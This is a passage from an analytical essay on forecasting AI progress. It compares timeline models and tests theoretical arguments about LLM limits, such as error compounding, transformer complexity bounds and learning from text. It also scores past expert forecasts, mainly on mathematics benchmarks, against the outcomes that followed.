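| Keep only the full model's runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

These dates are closer together than the evidence justifies, because they all draw on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic. The last date also comes from a small and unusual set of runs, since a speed-up of 1.7 times was very unlikely under the model. If the model's structure is wrong, those runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. The group could not establish why the model had missed the acceleration, and warned that it had published quickly and might have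 made modelling errors.

The public evidence is also weaker than the conclusions suggest. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Lorica notes that in the public data, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI accounted for 80% of a 1.4-times acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI has generally improved fastest.

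### Why Erdil expects 2040

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doesn't think the evidence supports dates this early. In a discussion that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil traced most of the disagreement with Kokotajlo to the software-only singularity. In this scenario, chips and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AI systems use them so much more efficiently that each generation speeds up the next. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

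That difference is enough to produce very different dates. Suppose Erdil sees a 20% chance of such an explosion before 2029, with full automation following almost at once. His median for full automation would be 2040 if he also gave it a 37.5% chance of arriving by 2040 when no explosion happens before 2029, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. Raising the 20% to 50%, with nothing else changed, would move the median to the end of 2028. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either one calls for serious planning.

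Each doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the last because the easy ideas run out, but it also makes AI researchers more productive. Whether progress in a model speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. If each doubling requires 50% more research than the last and makes AI researchers 67% more productive, each takes 10% less time than the one before (1.5/1.67 = 0.9), as on the AI 2027 curve. If AI researchers become only 36% more productive, each doubling takes 10% longer. Starting from a first doubling of four months, 20 doublings would take 35 months in the first case and 19 years in the second.

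Kokotajlo's forecast requires the productivity gains to stay ahead for a long time. It also requires researchers to make much more progress with the same computing power for experiments, so the exponents in functions like Cotra's are important. Erdil treats the supply of real-world data as roughly fixed, while Kokotajlo expects AI's need for large amounts of data, and many of its other present limitations, to disappear once AI research is automated.

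Erdil may also think that AI has further to go before the loop can start. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an unofficial account of an earlier conversation with Matthew Barnett, attributes Erdil's longer timelines to his view that agency may be a much harder problem than specialized intelligence. In that conversation, on Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil recalled that in a 2023 discussion Kokotajlo's timelines were about a third as long as Cotra's, which were about a third as long as his own.

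For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If 2027 passes without automated research, that would be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's model, but only weak evidence for a forecast of 2040 over one of, say, 2032.

### What a model adds to judgment

Experts still use their judgment to choose a model's threshold, exponents and curve shape, and the AI Futures Project describes many of its parameter values as intuitive guesses. But a model lets other people see which guesses produce the date and change them. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, did this with the AI 2027 code by setting the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero.

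A model can also be shown to be wrong before its date arrives. A forecast of "2029" alone can't be contradicted until 2029, but the AI Futures Model implied how fast research should be moving in November 2026, so METR's estimate could count as evidence against it three years early. Using a model also requires an expert's beliefs to be consistent with each other. Cotra, for example, worked out what a doubling of overall progress implied about researchers' productivity.

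Readers can mistake a model's detail for evidence. titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on what titotal considered a shoddy toy model, and argued that extra parameters make a forecast worse when there is little data to set them. Simulations produce a precise distribution of dates, but its width reflects only the uncertainties that the modellers included.

In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo felt that the milestone could not be more than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model and adopted a later date than intuition suggested. If METR's estimate is right, both adjustments went in the wrong direction.

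## Testing arguments from theory

The AI Futures Project assumed in its simulations that present methods can lead to automated research, so the main open question was when. Many skeptics reject that assumption, arguing from theory that a certain kind of system can never have a certain ability, however much computing power it uses. Others argue from theory that nothing important stands in the way. Anyone who fully accepts such an argument can derive a forecast from it. For example, if LLMs can't carry out long projects, the chance that an LLM will finish one is zero in every future year.

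A forecaster can test an argument of this kind in four steps:

1. State the premise, including which systems it covers.
2. Find the idealization, meaning the simplifying assumption that real systems may not meet.
3. Derive something observable that should happen if the argument is right and shouldn't if it is wrong.
4. Look at what happened.

### Errors that compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made the best-known argument that LLMs are a dead end. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called them "doomed" because they are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time and add each token to the input for the next. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

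P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is 1%, the chance of a correct answer is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun adds on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling LLMs doomed at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land.

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is sound. The conclusion depends on whether real errors are independent and impossible to correct. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of the argument, measures the distance between the model's output and the correct one in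 a way that can never shrink as the text gets longer, even if the model notices a mistake and redoes the calculation.

Tokens also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that only 5–10% of tokens really depend on distant parts of the text. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest almost never go wrong, the answer has about a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% chance of error. But nobody has measured both error rates on the same benchmark, so this is a hypothesis about why long outputs can stay accurate.

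Even with LeCun's assumptions, the formula doesn't imply a ceiling. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to give the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with a success rate *s* when it gets each step right with probability *p*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For a 50% success rate, *H* is 69 steps if *p* is 99%, 693 if it is 99.9% and 6,931 if it is 99.99%. Small gains in accuracy therefore produce large gains in length, and the formula implies steady exponential growth in time horizons if developers keep reducing the error rate by a constant factor. To establish a limit, a skeptic also has to show that the error rate can't keep falling. Coveney and Succi (2025) attempt this in *The wall confronting large language models*, arguing from scaling laws that making LLMs reliable enough for scientific work is intractable.

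Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions by giving models a dictionary of words with numbers attached and telling them which words to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, the best of the first group of models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Errors were not independent, which made performance worse than LeCun's formula suggests. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's record of earlier turns, it made more mistakes later. Reasoning models, which are also autoregressive, didn't have this problem. In a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. With a constant error rate, even a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps requires fewer than about one error in 3,000 steps.

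METR's tasks offer a test closer to real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord gave up this model after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible one. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon, Hamilton's curve can be written as

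P(success) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
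| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do much better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. They may be correcting their errors, but the tasks may also vary in difficulty. If an agent finds some tasks easy and others impossible, most failures will come early and the tasks still in progress will mostly be easy ones, so the measured failure rate will fall even if the agent never corrects an error.

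The new curve puts the longest task that an agent can do 99% of the time at a twentieth of the length that METR's logistic curve implies, and Ord notes that we can't tell from the data which curve is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. So LeCun's worry may still apply to work in which almost no mistakes are acceptable.

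As a forecast about length, though, the argument has failed. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. In May, an OpenAI model wrote hundreds of pages of reasoning to reach a correct mathematical proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Even 100 pages of 500 tokens each would make 50,000 tokens, and with a 1% chance of a fatal error per token, the odds of success would be about 1 in 10^218. No feasible number of attempts would have helped. Either errors are extremely rare or the model recovers from most of them.

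Developers can also correct errors from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks it takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. The researchers gave each move to a separate LLM call and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each call is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

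1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

When *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The system solved the puzzle perfectly, using fairly small models without special reasoning training. But the researchers had divided the puzzle into steps in advance, and few real projects can be divided so neatly. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step.

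A defender of LeCun could count voting and reasoning training as the "major redesign" he asked for. The argument would then stand, but it would no longer apply to the systems companies now sell.

### Accuracy that falls to zero

The same puzzle had already featured in a dispute about whether models reason at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested models on increasingly large versions of four kinds of puzzle. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on small puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning models can handle larger puzzles before they fail but have the same fundamental limitations as ordinary models.

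Their conclusion depends on treating a complete, correct list of moves as a measure of reasoning. But accuracy will also collapse if a model uses the right procedure and makes occasional errors, because each extra disk in the Towers of Hanoi doubles the number of moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) analyzes this effect in the Apple puzzles and finds that success falls fastest in the Towers of Hanoi. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution when errors are independent and occur at a constant rate.

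| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost zero | 1.7% |

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote according to its acknowledgments, raised other objections. Some of the puzzles had no solution, and some answers exceeded the limit on how much a model could write. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but follows a simple rule. The comment recommended accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves.

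Meyerson and colleagues defend the puzzle as a test of reliability, because some real tasks allow no errors. An office that hires someone to follow a 1,000-step procedure will care about a failure whatever its cause. The cause matters to a forecaster, however, because lower error rates, outside tools and voting should all help if models know the procedure but slip while carrying it out, and may do little if models can't reason. Sinha and colleagues favor the first explanation because the models followed the correct plan for many steps before failing, and the later 20-disk solution supports that explanation. Neither result shows that a model could devise a plan for a puzzle unlike any it has seen.

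### What one pass through a network can compute

Some limits on LLMs have been proved. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks that process the whole input through the same fixed number of layers for each new token, however hard the question is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that if the precision of the numbers inside such a network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, any problem the network can solve in one pass is in uniform TC⁰. This is a class of problems that a very large number of simple processors could solve together in a fixed number of rounds.

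Many ordinary problems probably lie outside that class. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time need more than a tiny amount of memory (L ≠ P). If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the limit to transformers with much higher precision than any practical system uses.

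The theorem concerns perfect answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer could still solve every case that anyone cares about. It also covers only one pass, while LLMs write text by repeatedly reading their own earlier output, which Merrill and Sabharwal noted falls outside their formal setup. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they proved that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate steps it can write. The gain is small if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length. If it can grow polynomially, transformers with a slightly modified design can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

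A network with a fixed number of layers probably can't follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in one pass. But if it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each pass has to handle only one swap, and the written list serves as its memory.

This suggests that models that write out their reasoning should differ observably from models that don't. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes. The horizon without written reasoning had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, about half as fast as the horizon for agents that could write out their reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute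 most of the gains since then to written reasoning.

The theorem was a useful guide to where progress might come from for anyone who read its conditions, which gave a reason to expect gains from intermediate steps. Anyone who took it as a limit on LLMs in general would have ruled out much of what the models later did. Nobody could have used it to predict the three minutes or the doubling time, because it concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit.

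### Learning from text alone

Other arguments concern what a model can learn from its training data. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the link between words and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagined two people on separate islands who send messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

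One reply, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and ideas. Most people who understand the word "quark", for example, have never observed one and learned its meaning from explanations in other words. A different reply comes from an experiment in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered positions. A model can therefore learn from sequences of symbols about something it has never seen, at least in a small and perfectly regular world.

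Guerzhoy has also argued, against Bender and Koller, that the history of physics bears on whether a machine could learn to predict physical processes. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy argues that the answer depends on the learner's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern its design makes easy to learn.

If the octopus argument applied to practical skill, models should fail at questions that require knowledge of objects they have never perceived, but they usually don't. The octopus could learn only from two islanders' messages, while LLMs have read a great deal about bears and weapons. Developers also now train many models on images and reward them for code that runs, so these models no longer learn from form alone and the original argument doesn't cover them. Bender and Koller may still be right about understanding,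 but a capability forecaster only needs to know whether a model's answers will work.

In his lecture, LeCun supports the worry about text with numbers. An LLM of the time had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, so in that time they have carried about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than 50 times as much as the LLM's training data. The comparison treats all bytes as equally useful, although one moment of vision is usually much like the next. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still learn to speak and reason. The argument is more persuasive for physical skills, such as LeCun's example of clearing a dinner table, than for office work or mathematics.

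### A proof that learning intelligence is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning from data cannot produce human-like intelligence in a practical amount of time. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can sample as many examples as needed of how people behave in different situations. The engineer must find a program of limited length that chooses human-like behavior more often than chance, by a margin that can be small.

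Their proof compares this task with a known hard problem. Given some data, the problem is to decide whether a short program predicts the data perfectly or whether no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that any method that could do the engineer's job could also solve this problem. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve it, so none can do the engineer's job.

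Guerzhoy objects that the informal argument is about human behavior, but the proof requires a method that can learn from any data that a computer can generate efficiently. This includes data that nobody could learn to predict, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behavior has far more structure; someone who models chess moves, for instance, can rule out every illegal move from the start. To illustrate the problem, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with recognizing the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

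To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and show that data about it is hard to learn from. They would also have to account for inductive biases, since a method that can't learn everything may be well suited to the patterns in human behavior. Picking out an especially hard part of human behavior doesn't help much, because AI may not need to learn that part. For example, nobody needs a machine to predict messages that people have encrypted with a secret random key, which no machine can learn to do.

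The theorem's bar is low enough to allow a rough check against existing models. OpenAI's best model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 48%, far better than a random guess among many thousands of possible tokens. Predicting the next token is only one narrow kind of human behavior, and van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their result concerns problems that grow without limit. Still, that result gives no reason to expect trouble at the problem sizes developers work with. Guerzhoy's objection doesn't show that AGI is achievable, and he doesn't claim it does, so the question remains as open as it was before the proof.

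### Arguments that expect few limits

The simplest optimistic argument starts from the human brain, a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. General intelligence therefore can't require impossible materials or enormous amounts of energy. If a computer can reproduce whatever the brain does that matters for intelligence, then a machine can be as intelligent as a person. Some philosophers doubt that a computer can reproduce everything about a mind, including consciousness, but the argument depends only on whether it can reproduce the mind's abilities.

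The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but that doesn't imply anything we could observe in a particular decade. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible thousands of years before people built an airplane. Moravec could get a date from the brain only by adding estimates of computing power, and he later moved that date by 30 years. Someone can also believe that AGI is coming without believing that today's leading method will produce it. In the same lecture, LeCun calls LLMs doomed and states that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains.

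Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) comes closer to a forecast. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power, mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with learning to defeat one of the best Go players in 2016.

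The argument assumes that computing power will keep getting cheaper and that a method has a way to measure its own success, which is easy in a game with a clear winner. It implies that systems with little built-in expertise should overtake specialized ones. Recent progress supports this, since LLMs have advanced rapidly without the built-in structure that about half of language researchers expected to be necessary for some problems.

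But Sutton's lesson held for both chess and Go, and the two victories came 19 years apart. Someone who knew in 1997 that general methods would win at Go still wouldn't have known when. The lesson also doesn't identify which method will win. Sutton was skeptical of LLMs in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, partly because they depend so heavily on text written by people. Much of the work that forecasters care about also provides little clear feedback. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November 2026 tests. It also notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

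### Can models only recombine known ideas?

Many skeptics have argued that LLMs can only recombine what is in their training data and therefore can't discover anything important. The difficulty is that "recombine" is ambiguous. If it means rearranging existing sentences or proofs, the argument implies that a model won't solve a prominent problem that experts have tried and failed to solve. LeCun made a similar prediction in his 2024 slides, which listed reasoning, planning and math among the things that LLMs are not good for.

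A mathematics problem provided a test in 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that for large *n*, a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this holds for every arrangement, so the number of pairs can never grow much faster than *n*. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was much higher, around *n*^(4/3).

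On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. This contradicts the conjecture because δ doesn't shrink as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI had not trained the model, a general-purpose reasoning model, specifically for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Outside mathematicians then verified the proof, although OpenAI showed them only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

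Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. It showed that suitable systems exist by using advanced results from algebraic number theory, a field few people had expected to be relevant to the problem.

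Some details support the view that models recombine. The tools already existed, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the experts who studied the answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one, but most had tried to prove Erdős right. She also found that the model had failed to credit similar ideas in earlier work. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested that the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed a fairly direct approach, but he guessed that such cases would turn out not to be rare.

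Even with these caveats, the prediction was wrong. The problem was famous, experts had worked on it for 80 years, and Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to this standard. A skeptic can still hold that models won't invent deep new concepts, but that is a much weaker claim. Human mathematicians get most of their results by applying known tools in new places, so a system that only recombines ideas in this way could still do a large share of mathematical research. But people can check a proof, so the disproof is weaker evidence about work in which nobody can quickly tell a good idea from a bad one.

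### What theory can settle

A theorem can prove that something is impossible under stated conditions. No future model that meets Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions will exceed the limit they proved. The result helps forecasters by identifying the condition that developers would have to change, and developers have strong reasons to change it. Theory rarely shows how long that will take, because it depends on money, experiments and how well a system has to perform before people can use it.

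A forecaster can treat this kind of argument as a crux instead of accepting or rejecting it completely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a theoretical obstacle blocks present methods from reaching AGI. They give AGI by 2035 a 15% chance if the obstacle is real, because developers might find another method in time, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Their overall forecast is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 60%, or 37.5%. Convincing proof of the obstacle would lower the forecast to 15%, and a convincing refutation would raise it to 60%.

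A proof that AGI is possible would usually change a forecast much less. If the same person was already 95% sure that machines can match human intelligence, the proof would raise their forecast for 2035 only from 37.5% to about 39.5%.

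## Checking past forecasts against outcomes

We can score a forecaster's record over many forecasts, but no single outcome can prove a forecast of 37.5% right or wrong. Several large sets of AI forecasts have reached their target dates since 2023. Most of the forecasts that missed badly were too low, especially on mathematics.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. If the forecaster gives the event a probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

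(*p* − *o*)².

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and one who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

In late 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed people on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of several risks from its models in 2025. Epoch AI reports median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

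If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so honest forecasts get the best expected score. The second term depends only on the question, so even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 when the true chance is 50%, but only 0.02 when it is 2%. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

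Ranges need a different test, called coverage, which is the share of ranges that contain the outcome. A 50% range should contain the outcome half the time, and an 80% range four times in five. Measuring coverage takes many questions. On ten independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 50% ranges would contain three or fewer of the outcomes about 17% of the time. Coverage also doesn't reward precision, since a forecaster can reach the right coverage by mixing very wide ranges with very narrow ones.

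### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions in 2022. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. Four were about AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to each result.

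| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the first three tests, language models scored well above what forecasters had expected. On the Olympiad, the Brier score is 0.84 for the experts' forecast of 8.6% and 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%, so the two look almost equally bad. The logarithmic score, −ln *p* for an event that happens, gives 2.5 and 3.8. This separates the forecasts more clearly, so it suits questions where the difference between a 2% and a 9% chance matters.

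Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI may also be partly due to enthusiasm for their own field. On climate technology, the experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but this time their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert forecast was $3.50 and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50.

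Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk, so the scores don't show which side to trust about that risk.

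The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier contest from 2021 to 2023, with similar results. Sarma and colleagues report that the result on the MATH benchmark was far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Professional superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

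### A closer set of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey produced much better forecasts. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). The respondents were unusually bullish, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Some also gave 80% ranges, and Epoch AI calculated how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

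| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Outcome | 80% ranges holding the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
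| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Pooling the responses gives coverage of 81% for the five benchmarks, almost exactly what it should be, and 65% for revenue and public concern. The OSWorld entry may be too high, because Epoch AI revised that result upward from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best had been 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were generally much too low, and those made afterward were somewhat too high. The overall median fell between them. On Cybench, some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

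The survey gave respondents a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from the correct starting point would have brought revenue to about $22 billion. The outdated number explains around 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year instead of 3.4-fold.

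### LEAP's forecasts for mathematics

LEAP's panelists first forecast FrontierMath scores in mid-2025. The question covered the benchmark's first three tiers, which range from problems for strong undergraduates to problems that need a specialist. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert forecast a best score of 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The best score was about 41% at the end of 2025, and Todd reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026, passing the 2030 forecast more than four years early. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cited the panel's 2027 and 2030 figures as what experts expected.

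The experts' written reasons show where some of them went wrong. One mathematician doubted that LLMs would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it takes a kind of creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language. Others thought the fastest progress was over. A panelist who gave a high forecast reasoned instead that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so gains would speed up as scores approached 50%.

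The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

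In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, solved a second problem by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

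Given these outcomes, the median forecast for 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81. Some panelists may have given low numbers because of the prize rules rather than their views on AI. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many of the low forecasters argued that this made the early dates almost impossible. If LEAP waited for a prize before resolving the question, the answer for 2027 would formally be no, although the question as asked was about solving a problem.

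AI researchers had been even further off. Todd reports that in the December 2024 ESPAI, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of this kind was about 2054. AI did it in less than two years. Under a looser reading of the question, the achievement would date only slightly earlier, to May 2026, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) includes one mathematician's judgment that the paper would have deserved acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found many other successes. It reviewed papers that made substantive use of AI and counted 717 named open problems, of which only 103 remained open and 93 were partly solved.

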